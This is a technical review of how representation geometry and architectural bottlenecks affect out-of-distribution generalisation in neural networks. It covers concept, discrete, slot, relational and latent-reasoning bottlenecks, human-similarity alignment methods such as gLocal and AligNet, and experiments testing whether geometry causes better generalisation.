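A concept bottleneck lets through only scores for properties that people have chosen, such as wing colour or beak shape. The encoder learns to predict these properties from labelled images, and the head predicts the species from the scores. Pang Wei Koh and other researchers introduced this version in 2020 and tested it on bird photographs whose backgrounds they had changed, so that each species had its own kind of background in training and a different one in the test. Networks with the bottleneck made fewer test errors than networks without it. A likely reason is that many species share a wing colour, so each property appeared against many backgrounds in training.

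Information about the background can still leak through the scores. Suppose that the encoder gives "yellow wings" a score of 0.9 for yellow-winged birds over water and 0.8 for those over land. Both scores round to the correct label, 1, but a head can tell the backgrounds apart with a threshold at 0.85. With equal numbers of each, encoding the background this way raises the average concept loss only slightly, from 0.163 if every bird scored 0.85 to 0.164. If the encoder and head are trained together and the background predicts the species, training to reduce the species loss favours this encoding.

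Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would close this channel for leakage, but it would also discard the encoder's uncertainty about features such as a blurred wing. A strict bottleneck also fails if the list of concepts is incomplete. If two equally common species differ only in leg colour, and leg colour is not on the list, no head can identify them correctly more than half the time. Leakage could then raise accuracy on familiar data, so developers may be tempted to allow it.

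### Codes from a fixed list

A discrete bottleneck replaces each representation with the nearest entry in a list. In *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2022), Träuble, Goyal and colleagues gave each entry a key, which determines when the network selects it, and a value, which the network passes on.

1. A frozen pretrained encoder turned the image into a vector.
2. Fixed random matrices turned this vector into 256 short vectors of 14 numbers each.
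3. Each short vector selected the nearest of 4,096 keys in its own list, called a codebook, and fetched the value paired with that key.
4. The network averaged the 256 values, which had one number per class, and converted the average into class probabilities.

The keys came from unlabelled images in another dataset and stayed fixed afterwards. Training changed only the values that an image had fetched.

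To see why this limits forgetting, suppose that representations lie on a line with keys at 0, 1, 2 and 3. A network first learns cats near 0 and dogs near 1, then trains only on lorries near 3. The later training changes only the value at key 3. A linear head, however, has one set of weights for the whole line, so raising its score for lorries also changes its scores for cats and dogs.

Träuble and colleagues tested the key-value bottleneck by training on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, for 2,000 passes per pair, without returning to earlier classes. Linear heads and small networks forgot most of what they had learned. The bottleneck reached 91.3% accuracy with a CLIP encoder and 81.5% with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, about the same as when it trained on all ten classes together. With a ConvMixer, another image encoder, it reached 77.3%, against 71% for the best earlier method that could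 work under these conditions.

The distribution shift in these experiments came from the order of the training data. The final test used the same ten classes as training, so the results don't show that the method works on data from a new hospital or on a new drawing style.

Träuble and colleagues proved a more limited result for test-time shifts, which add no error if every changed input still selects the same keys as the original. With keys at 0 and 1, an input at 0.45 can move to 0.49 without any effect, but at 0.51 it is closer to the other key and fetches a different value. With 256 codebooks, the output changes less abruptly, because a moderate change to the input alters only some of the fetched values. The guarantee could cover slight noise or blur, but a photograph and a sketch of the same bird would probably select many different keys, including some whose values were never updated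 in training.

The method also depends heavily on the frozen encoder. It reached only 66.3% with SwAV and 62.5% with DINO, two encoders pretrained without labels. If the encoder places two classes close together, they share keys, and learning one overwrites the other. Keys with too few dimensions make this sharing more likely, while keys with too many need more data to cover the space. The best size was about 8 to 12 dimensions. Träuble and colleagues accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for compression, so an ordinary linear head may be better if all the classes are available from the start.

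### One vector per object

Slot attention (Locatello et al., 2020) divides an image among a small number of vectors called slots, with the aim of giving each object its own slot.

1. An encoder turns the image into a grid of patch vectors that include each patch's position.
2. Each patch gets a matching score with every slot, and a softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. Each slot updates itself using an average of the patches, weighted by its shares. Steps 2 and 3 repeat several times.
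4. A decoder draws an image and a mask for each slot. At every pixel the masks add up to 1, and the output is the average of the slots' images, weighted by the masks.

The slots compete because their shares of each patch must add up to 100%. If a patch has scores of 2 and 0 for two slots, the first slot gets 88% of the patch and the second gets 12%. If the second score rises to 4, the shares are reversed. The masks create the same competition in the output, so one object can hide another, which is not possible in an additive decoder.

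*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* compares slot models with a Wasserstein autoencoder, which has no slots, on withheld combinations of shape and colour or shape and rotation. The last row is for a simplified single-slot model, which separates one object from the background. The figures are reconstruction errors.

| Withheld combination | Slots, training | Slots, withheld | No slots, training | No slots, withheld |
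|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes, pills in half of the colours | 1.63 | 9.76 | 18.66 | 180.34 |
| dSprites, hearts in half of the rotations | 1.50 | 3.06 | 7.10 | 14.20 |
| Pentominoes, four shapes in half of the rotations | 1.11 | 2.15 | 5.30 | 10.55 |

On 3DShapes, reconstructions with an error below 20 tend to look the same as the original, so the slot model succeeded on pills in new colours. On dSprites the threshold is 10, but the slot model visibly distorted the rotated hearts even though its error was only 3.06. The average error is probably low because the notch in a heart covers few pixels.

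*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* attributes the distortion to missing local features. A notch at a new angle is a pattern of pixels that no training image contained. Pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares, test this explanation because they all consist of straight edges and right angles. When a rotation of one shape is withheld, its edges and corners still appear at that angle in training images of other shapes. The single-slot model drew the withheld rotations well, but the autoencoder without slots did not.

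The model could also draw shapes it had never seen. The error was 2.47 with one of the twelve shapes withheld altogether and 2.63 with three withheld. With six withheld, it rose to 6.37, and some drawings had blurred corners or resembled a different shape. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

Competition between slots can't explain the success on pentominoes, since this model had only one slot. The way it gathers patches and draws each position may matter more. The simplification to one slot was needed partly because, with more slots than objects, several slots tended to split one pentomino.

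Although the single-slot model drew withheld combinations well, a shape classifier using its slot had 97.7% accuracy on familiar combinations and 49.9% on withheld ones. A linear classifier couldn't identify the shapes reliably even on the training images. A model that assembles edges and corners can thus reproduce a new combination without representing its factors in a form a linear classifier can use.

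Large segmentation models can also separate objects. Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, can outline objects in ordinary photographs, so a designer can cut out each object and encode it separately, without learned slots. But better outlines would not by themselves fix the problem with the rotated hearts, because each heart was already alone on a plain background. Cutting objects out also removes context, which would hurt performance if the right answer depended on the background or on the relation between two objects.

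### Only the similarities between items

Some rules depend on how items relate to each other rather than on what they are. In the sequence circle, square, circle, the first and third items match and the second differs. A network trained on raw representations could learn this pattern as a fact about circles and squares, and fail on star, triangle, star.

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, review a family of models that avoid this problem. In a simple version, the encoder turns each item into a vector of length 1, the network computes the inner product of every pair, and the head receives only the resulting table. If different shapes have vectors at right angles, both sequences give this table:

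| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The head can't treat the two sequences differently, because its inputs are identical. This holds however flexible the head is, and needs no training on stars or triangles. More generally, rotating all the item vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so the rule can't depend on the directions the encoder uses for particular items.

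The bottleneck makes the rule independent of the items, but the encoder still has to give new items distinct vectors. If it gives stars and triangles vectors with a cosine of 0.95, every entry in the table is close to 1, and the sequence looks like three copies of the same item.

*A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a relational bottleneck can also lead a network to discover separate representations of the feature dimensions that matter for its task. Inner products suit representations of this kind. If an item's vector is u(colour) + v(shape), and all colour vectors are at right angles to all shape vectors, the similarity of two items is

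u(colour 1) · u(colour 2) + v(shape 1) · v(shape 2)

Each factor then contributes its own term, so changing an item's colour has the same effect on the similarity whatever its shape.

A relational bottleneck is a poor choice when identity matters. A head that receives only similarities can detect that two traffic lights have the same colour but not that both are red. The inner product of two unit vectors is also the same in either order, so it can't show which of two objects is larger. A designer can add a separate path for identity or use a similarity that depends on order, but either change gives the head another way to learn facts about particular items.

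### Intermediate states anchored to discrete values

Bottlenecks can also act inside a computation with many steps. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, trained small transformers on arithmetic problems in which some variables depend on others. For example, given a = 20, b = 2 and c = 6, the model must compute d = a + b, e = b + c and f = d × e. All results are remainders after division by 23, so f is 15 instead of 176. Training problems had up to 32 variables and test problems up to 128. A problem counted as solved only if every value was correct.

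That standard is demanding for long problems. If each value were correct 99.9% of the time, and errors were independent, a network would solve 97% of problems with 32 variables but only 88% of those with 128. In practice, one wrong value also spoils every value that depends on it.

The network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for deeper problems. In the example, the first pass should fill in a, b and c, the second d and e, and the third f. After each pass, the training loss covers all the values that the network should have filled in so far.

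The bottleneck comes between passes. At each position in the text, the network chooses the most likely option for each of four factors: the type of symbol, the variable's name, the operation and the value. It discards everything else and builds the next pass's input by adding together one learned vector for each choice.

The bottleneck returns the state to the nearest allowed value after every pass, which stops small errors from accumulating. Suppose that neighbouring values are 1 apart and each pass adds an error of 0.1. Without the bottleneck, the state is off by 0.6 after six passes, so it is closer to the wrong value. Returning to the nearest value resets the error to zero after each pass. To deal with larger errors, Altabaa and colleagues also corrupted some values at random during training, so that the network learned to correct them on the next pass.

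| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Trained only on final answers | Failed beyond small problems, even within the training sizes |
| Trained to write out each step | Nearly perfect up to 32 variables, good up to about 40, then a rapid fall |
| Repeated block with checked steps, continuous states | Better than writing out steps, but a slow decline as problems grew |
| The same with discrete states | A much smaller decline |
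| The same with discrete states and error correction | Nearly perfect at every size up to 128 |

The third and fourth rows give the clearest evidence for the bottleneck, because both versions have the repeated block and the same checks on each step. The value of error correction is harder to judge, because it gave no significant improvement with two layers per block and worked only with four, and the best network with correction was also wider than the best one without it. A two-layer network with discrete states but no correction reached 99.98% on the larger problems, although this was the best of several random seeds.

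Altabaa and colleagues also examined how that two-layer network solved its problems. In each pass, the first layer copied the names of the variables in an equation, and the second used those names to find the variables' values elsewhere in the text, then added the values. Looking up a value by name works the same way in a text of any length, which helps to explain why the network could handle larger problems. The method of encoding positions was also critical, and encoding relative distance worked best by far.

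Some of the success comes from help that may not be available for other tasks. The designers knew the right procedure, supplied the correct value for each step and matched the number of passes to the problem's depth. They also chose the best version of each method by its average accuracy on problems of 8 to 128 variables, which includes the test sizes. The networks that wrote out their steps were small and trained from scratch, so their limit of about 40 variables doesn't carry over to large language models.

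The four factors fit this task exactly, because every correct intermediate state is one of the available options. If a step could produce 15.4 but the options were all whole numbers, the network would lose the fraction on every pass. It would also lose information about uncertainty, since the next pass treats a value with a probability of 51% as certain and discards the 49% alternative.

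## Copying the similarity structure of human judgements

The penalties and bottlenecks described so far encourage a geometry, such as evenly spread variance or parallel directions, that their designers chose on general grounds. Another approach trains a network to place two images close together if people judge them to be similar. People usually cope with unfamiliar data better than vision networks do, so copying their sense of similarity might help a network to generalise.

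### Odd-one-out judgements

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. The public THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million such judgements, made by 12,340 people about 1,854 images, each of a different kind of object.

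A network's choice follows from its representations. If S_ab is the similarity of images a and b, such as the inner product of their representations, the probability that they are the most similar of the three pairs is

p(a,b) = exp(S_ab) / (sum of exp(S) over the three pairs)

Suppose that S is 2 for the fox and cat, 1 for the fox and starfish, and 0 for the cat and starfish. The starfish is then the odd one out with a probability of 67%, the cat with 24% and the fox with 9%. The alignment loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the odd one out that the person chose.

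Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, point out that a classifier only needs to make its classes separable and can otherwise arrange them in any way. Nothing in the ordinary training loss directly encourages tabby cats to be closer to other cats than to raccoons. Complete neural collapse would put every pair of classes equally far apart.

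### Why a direct fit damages fine distinctions

Early work adjusted a trained network's representations without retraining it. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) kept the features fixed and learned a weight for each, so that the weighted similarities matched people's similarity ratings (*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*).

Muttenthaler and colleagues instead replaced each representation x with Wx + b, and fitted W and b to THINGS. Their first version, the naive transform, minimised the alignment loss plus λ‖W‖². The transformed representation matched human choices much better than the original, but was much worse for learning new classes from a few examples.

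The THINGS triplets are random, so people's choices depend mostly on broad categories such as animals and vehicles. The penalty shrinks any weight that doesn't help predict those choices. A direction that separates two breeds of dog would rarely help, so the transform tends to remove it. In a CLIP network, only 12.2% of ImageNet images kept the same nearest neighbour after the transform.

The repaired version, gLocal, changes the penalty to λ‖W − aI‖², where I is the identity matrix and a is the average of W's diagonal entries. This pulls W towards a uniform rescaling, which would preserve relative distances. A second loss penalises changes in each image's similarities to other images, with most weight on its closest neighbours. With both changes, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour.

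| CLIP representation | Match with human choices | Accuracy from five examples per class | Anomaly detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.71% | 67.71% | 90.16% |
| Naive transform | 60.13% | 47.62% | 92.79% |
| gLocal | 60.05% | 69.91% | 95.19% |

Preserving the neighbours barely reduced agreement with people. The naive transform harmed performance on some tasks, but it helped this network detect images from unfamiliar classes.

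The gains from gLocal were largest on broad categories. On Entity-13, which sorts ImageNet classes into 13 groups and tests on subclasses absent from the examples, accuracy rose from 65.34% to 71.94%. On textures, it rose only from 62.84% to 63.27%, and two CLIP networks with different pretraining data did slightly worse. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved on the broad categories but hardly at all elsewhere. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that these networks may lack the concepts people use, which a linear transform of their existing features can't add.

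They also trained on false judgements, in which the odd one out was never the image the person had picked. This either left the representation unchanged or made it substantially worse, so training on triplets isn't enough to produce the benefit.

The kind of similarity people judge also affects which tasks benefit. *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations* (Sundaram and colleagues, 2024) found mixed effects on transfer, and cites work in which mid-level similarity judgements produced representations suited to image retrieval, while low-level ones worked better for image reconstruction. *Beginning with You* (2025) used about 20,000 human triplets at the start of pretraining. The gains were largest on benchmarks whose objects overlapped with those in the triplets, which suggests that a small set of judgements may not help much with unfamiliar objects.

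### How AligNet works

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) addressed the shortage of human data with a method called AligNet. AligNet uses the human judgements to train a teacher network, which then labels many more images for student networks.

1. The teacher starts as SigLIP-So400m, a network pretrained on images and text. Its weights stay frozen while a transform Wx + b learns to match THINGS. The targets are estimates of how people's choices would divide among the three images, so the teacher also learns which triplets are ambiguous.
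2. The teacher computes representations of 1.28 million ImageNet images, and a clustering algorithm divides them into 500 groups. Each new triplet has two images from one group and one from another.
3. For each of ten million triplets, the teacher's similarities give a probability for each pair, using the formula above.
4. The student trains all its weights to reproduce these probabilities.

If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q the student's, the student's loss is

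average over triplets of Σ p · log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ is the student's starting weights. The second term limits how much of its pretraining the student loses. If the teacher gives the probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% from the earlier example and the student gives each pair a third, the triplet adds about 0.27 to the loss.

Like a relational bottleneck, the first term depends only on inner products, so a teacher that represents each image with 1,152 numbers can train a student that uses 768.

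The transform raised the teacher's agreement with human judgements on the THINGS dataset from 44.24% to 61.7%. Random guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement between people sets a ceiling of about 66.67%.

The large set of generated triplets seems to be necessary. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, reports tests of students trained directly on THINGS. In almost all cases, this training lowered their accuracy on ImageNet from one example per class. They also matched held-out human judgements less well than students trained with AligNet, a sign that they had overfitted to the 1,854 images.

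### How the distances change

In a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet (ViT-B), lizards were originally close to some plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background. After AligNet training, they were closer to other animals.

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured this kind of change for many pairs of images. They expressed distances in standard deviations, because training also tends to enlarge all the representations.

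| Pair of images | Example | Change in relative distance, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Same narrow category | Two golden retrievers | −1.73 |
| Same basic category | Poodle and golden retriever | −1.51 |
| Same broad category | Owl and poodle | −0.75 |
| Different broad categories | Owl and truck | +0.40 |

The loss doesn't include these categories, so their order must come from the teacher's labels and the clustered triplets. The result differs from neural collapse because some classes end up closer to each other than to the rest.

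AligNet also concentrated more of the variance in the first 5 to 15 directions, which would normally lower the effective dimension. In the networks that Chou and colleagues studied, a lower effective dimension tended to go with worse transfer, but AligNet mostly improved transfer. Transfer may depend more on which directions carry the variance than on how many do.

### Results on new data

The first test measured accuracy on new tasks, using a linear probe trained on one labelled image per class. AligNet raised accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets, including ones of birds, flowers and scenes. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

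The four BREEDS benchmarks test networks on new subpopulations of familiar classes. For example, a probe might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles. AligNet improved every network on all four. But the BREEDS images come from ImageNet, and AligNet drew its triplets from the whole ImageNet training set. The encoder had therefore already trained on poodles, with labels from a teacher that tends to place them near other dogs. Only the probe had not seen them, which is the easier of the two situations Dittadi and colleagues compared.

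Results from a network trained from random weights on AligNet's triplets alone support this reading. It did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the BREEDS benchmarks, but reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one example per class, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. Training on the triplets seems to give a network much of the ability that BREEDS measures but much less of what it needs for other tasks.

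ImageNet-A is a better test of unfamiliar images. It contains natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-A rose for every network in their main comparison, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

| Test set | Difference from ordinary photographs | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that networks find difficult | +5.6 points |
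| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and other corruption | +1.8 points |
| ImageNet-R | Sketches, sculptures and other renditions | +1.4 points |

The SigLIP students became slightly worse on the last two sets. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, AligNet had a negligible or harmful effect on performance on the out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet, but it still improved performance in most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests. AligNet may therefore help less as pretrained networks improve.

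### What the control models rule out

A student could improve by copying a strong teacher, whether or not that teacher was fitted to human judgements. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP teacher, without fitting it to THINGS. Most of the improvement in one-shot accuracy remained, so it came largely from the teacher and the distillation method. The human-aligned teacher still gave better results in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, and its advantage was small but statistically significant. The 32 improvements out of 40 are therefore evidence that the whole procedure helps, but only weak evidence that the human judgements do.

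The human data had a much clearer effect on the networks' similarity judgements. The researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people and measured how often each network matched the majority. These are the results for sets of three images from broadly different categories.

| Student | Original | Teacher without human data | Teacher with human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.10% | 56.15% | 67.72% |
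| DINOv2 | 57.38% | 49.37% | 68.56% |
| SigLIP | 46.88% | 51.72% | 68.47% |

One person matched the majority of the others only 61.92% of the time. The students could exceed this because a majority vote is more predictable than an individual's choice.

The two teachers also changed the geometry differently. With the unaligned teacher, images of the same narrow category moved apart in ViT-B, perhaps because the network separated them by colour or style. The researchers then asked 49 people to rate how similar the content was in 200 pairs of images on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the human-aligned version and at −0.12 with those from the unaligned version. The human judgements thus made the geometry more human-like, but this does not show that the new geometry caused the better accuracy.

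In another control, students trained on random triplets had substantially lower one-shot accuracy. About 99.7% of random triplets contain three different ImageNet classes, so a student rarely learns from them which images belong together. Triplets with two images from the same labelled class worked as well as those from the teacher's clusters. Choosing triplets with a closely related pair therefore matters, but the pair doesn't have to come from human-aligned clusters.

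Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that the human data mattered more than the teacher's strength on BREEDS, because the teacher, SigLIP-So400m, also improved when they fine-tuned it on the AligNet data. That improvement cannot have come from copying a stronger network. However, the clustered triplets might have helped even without human data, and testing the unaligned teacher on BREEDS would separate the two effects.

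Human judgements are also an imperfect target, because they vary with context and perhaps between cultures, and they contain errors that a designer may not want to copy.

### Training on recorded brain activity

Other researchers have matched networks to recordings of animals' brains. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) reviews this work. Some early studies matched a network's first layers to V1, the primary visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges. The networks became more robust, but random data with similar statistics helped about as much. Dapello and colleagues (2022) matched later layers to the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a higher visual area. They reported more human-like errors and greater robustness to small image changes designed to fool the network.

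Jain and colleagues trained a small network to classify CIFAR-100 images while matching three of its layers to macaque recordings from V1, V4 (an intermediate area) and the inferior temporal cortex. The total loss was

classification loss + Σ λ_area · (mismatch with that area)

They tried three measures of mismatch and tested each network on 19 kinds of image corruption. VICReg, which pulls the two representations together while keeping each spread out, significantly improved accuracy on four kinds: changes in contrast, changes in saturation, fog and frost. A contrastive loss significantly improved accuracy only on changes in contrast, and a loss based on correlations gave no significant improvement.

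They then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. With VICReg, this significantly reduced accuracy on nine kinds of corruption, including contrast, fog and frost. The shuffled version kept the terms that spread representations out, so those terms alone can't explain the benefit. Shuffling made no difference with the contrastive loss. With the correlation loss, it lowered accuracy on every corruption, but the correct recordings had not helped with this loss, so the drop shows only that mismatched recordings do harm. The network was only about 45% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, so the gains may not carry over to stronger networks.

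Brain recordings can also suggest which geometric properties to look for. *Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex* (2025) examined responses in mouse V1 to striped patterns at different angles. A decoder trained on a limited range of angles could generalise to angles outside it, and how well it did so correlated with the dimension and curvature of the surface formed by the responses. The researchers did not change either property independently, so the study does not show that either one causes better generalisation. They found a similar geometry in PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of natural videos, so a network may be able to learn this geometry without copying it from a brain.

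## Testing whether geometry causes better generalisation

Many of the methods above changed the geometry of a representation and improved accuracy on some kind of new data. The change in geometry may not have caused the improvement, because a penalty can also change which features the network learns, how large its weights are and how quickly it fits the data. Geometry can also change a great deal without affecting what the network does.

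### Different geometry, same predictions

A linear head computes Wz + b from the representation z. If A is any invertible matrix, we can replace z with Az and W with WA⁻¹:

(WA⁻¹)(Az) + b = Wz + b

Stretching the parallel layout of coloured shapes tenfold along one axis lowered its participation ratio from 2 to 1.02, but if the head's weights change to match, every prediction stays the same, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) therefore separates geometric properties that this kind of change to the representation can alter from those it can't.

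Parallelism scores belong to the first group. Stretching the bent layout tenfold along the diagonal raises the cosine between its two colour directions from 0 to 0.98, but a new colour decoder trained on the stretched squares still classifies only one of the two circles correctly. Additivity belongs to the second group, because any invertible linear map preserves sums of vectors.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much freedom this leaves in two-layer linear networks. They could arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights forced the geometry to reflect the task, but requiring low generalisation error or robustness to noisy inputs did not.

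Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how much errors in their weights affect the output. Suppose a network with one hidden unit outputs v · b · x, where the correct product of v and b is 1. If both weights have independent random errors with mean zero and variance s², the mean squared error at x = 1 is s²(v² + b²) + s⁴. The first term is 2s² when both weights are 1, but 100.01s² when b is 10 and v is 0.1. A penalty on the squared weights is also smaller when both weights are 1. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds that nonlinear networks have similar freedom in how they represent the same function, and shows that suitable constraints remove it.

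Geometry can affect generalisation when the encoder discards information, which no invertible map can do. It can also matter when a constraint favours some heads over others, or when a model is later trained on the representation. Whitening adds no information because it is invertible, so its benefit on Waterbirds must have come from changing what a penalised head learned.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

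Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's coordinates as input and gave its colour as output. Users chose their favourites from 15 pictures, and the software made altered copies of the networks that generated them.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network from random weights to reproduce a picture of a skull drawn by a bred network with the same architecture. The two pictures look identical, but the networks draw them differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and later layers build on it. In the trained network, the two sides stay different until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the trained network distort the picture.

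They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity in several separate places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, perhaps even in large models, and that this harms generalisation, creativity and later learning.

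A rotation alone could make a tidy representation look disorganised. Kumar, Clune and colleagues checked for this by examining principal components and changing the weights in random directions, and they still found the difference between the networks.

However, the skull experiment does not measure generalisation, because the network was trained on every pixel of the picture, leaving no new inputs to test. Kumar, Clune and colleagues instead argue that a network that computes the same rule separately in each context may fail to apply it where training data are sparse. They report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this error. They accept that it may have seen more examples without its representations becoming any less fractured, so its correct answers don't show whether less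 fractured representations generalise better.

### Forgetting in tidy and untidy networks

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, later compared networks that initially computed nearly the same function but had different internal organisation. They measured one practical consequence, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a network has already learned.

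In the simplest case, Lehman and Stanley compared two networks that computed |x|. They built one by hand from max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and trained the other on examples. They then trained both on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built network forgot much less, provided that the slope changed in small steps. It lost this advantage when the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't share the symmetry of |x|.

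We can see this in a smaller network with output w · (a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)), where all three weights start at 1. Training on positive inputs with very small steps changes w and a equally. When the slope on the positive side reaches 0.25, w and a are both 0.5, so the slope on the negative side has moved to 0.5. When training returns the positive slope to 1, w and a return to 1 and the negative side recovers completely. But a network with entirely separate weights for the two sides would do just as well, because its negative side would never move. The test therefore penalises entanglement but not fracture alone.

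Lehman and Stanley repeated the comparison on Picbreeder images, training on one part of the image and measuring damage to the rest. The bred networks again forgot less, unless the new target was arbitrary, such as an X painted on one side of the skull. Adding spare neurons to a bred network without changing its initial picture increased forgetting, and adding more neurons increased it further.

Their best evidence comes from ordinary networks trained to draw a butterfly. Adding a loss during initial training that encouraged left-right symmetry in the hidden layers reduced later forgetting by an average of 47% over 20 runs. Encouraging the wrong symmetry, between top and bottom, made forgetting worse, so the benefit depended on which geometry the loss encouraged. But these experiments measured how well a network kept what it had learned, not its accuracy on data from a new distribution.

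### Adding noise to a trained network

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) changed the geometry of trained networks directly by adding random noise to the layer before the head. The table shows how the strongest Gaussian noise affected CIFAR-10 accuracy. Effective dimension here means the participation ratio.

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Effective dimension, before and after | Change in accuracy |
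|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 86.8% | 9.8 → 229 | −1.5 points |
| ResNet34 | 85.9% | 9.2 → 226 | −1.7 points |
| DenseNet121 | 88.4% | 10 → 676 | −75.7 points |

Across all three networks and all noise levels, the change in effective dimension had a correlation of −0.94 with the change in accuracy. Yadav concludes that the geometry caused the loss of accuracy. But noise destroys information, because it moves images of different classes into the same region, where no head can separate them reliably. More noise increases both effective dimension and this overlap, so effective dimension and accuracy would correlate even if effective dimension had no influence on accuracy. Yadav tested four types of noise, but this doesn't separate the two explanations, because all four destroy information.

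The invertible-map argument gives a counterexample, because whitening the same layer and adjusting the head to match would raise the effective dimension to its maximum without changing any prediction. The size of the effect also varied greatly between networks. In the two ResNets, effective dimension rose more than twentyfold and accuracy fell by less than two points, so the pooled correlation depends heavily on DenseNet.

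Yadav also compared 52 pretrained image classifiers and found the opposite relationship. When Yadav adjusted for model size, classifiers with a higher effective dimension in their final representation tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.67 on ImageNet. Among eight language models fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the correlation was −0.96. A single causal effect of effective dimension would not easily explain all these results.

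In another test, Yadav removed the directions with the least variance. ResNet18 lost only 0.05 points with nine of its 512 directions left, but 3 points with eight. This matches neural collapse, which predicts that ten classes need nine directions. The other directions did little for these ten classes, but the test doesn't show whether they would help with new ones.

### Penalties that change one property

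Changing the geometry during training avoids corrupting a finished representation. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers. At every hidden layer, they penalised the squared cosine between the representations of images from the same class, which pushed these representations towards right angles to each other. With each of four activation functions, training accuracy stayed near 100% but test accuracy fell towards chance.

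This is stronger evidence than the noise experiment because the networks could still fit their training data. However, a network forced to give every picture of a 7 a different direction may have to rely on details of individual pictures, and learning those details could itself harm generalisation. Göring and colleagues report no comparison with an equally strong penalty on something irrelevant. The test images also came from the training distribution. Finally, the result shows that destroying class structure does harm, but it doesn't show that strengthening it beyond its usual level helps.

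Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used a penalty that either raised or lowered units' class selectivity, depending on the sign of the penalty's weight. They measured each unit's selectivity as (m − o)/(m + o), where m is its average activity for the class that activates it most and o is its average activity for the other classes.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Reducing it to 0.12 returned accuracy to about its original level, and reducing it further made accuracy worse. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at a weight of 5. Each setting had 20 runs.

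A network could satisfy this penalty by moving its selectivity from individual units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity, and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity in those combinations too. Their design is a good model for studies of geometry under distribution shift, although they tested only in-distribution accuracy.

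### Three treatments and one measure of invariance

*Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested networks under a distribution shift. During training, each network saw every category and every viewing condition, but only some combinations of the two. It was then tested on the missing combinations, such as a familiar car from an angle at which only other cars had appeared. The study used four datasets, three with new orientations or positions and one with new lighting, and three levels of variety in the training combinations.

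They tried three treatments on ResNet-18: training for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, tuning the momentum of batch normalisation, and adding a penalty on the distance between representations of two images from the same category. Longer training produced the largest gain in accuracy on missing combinations, 22.2 points.

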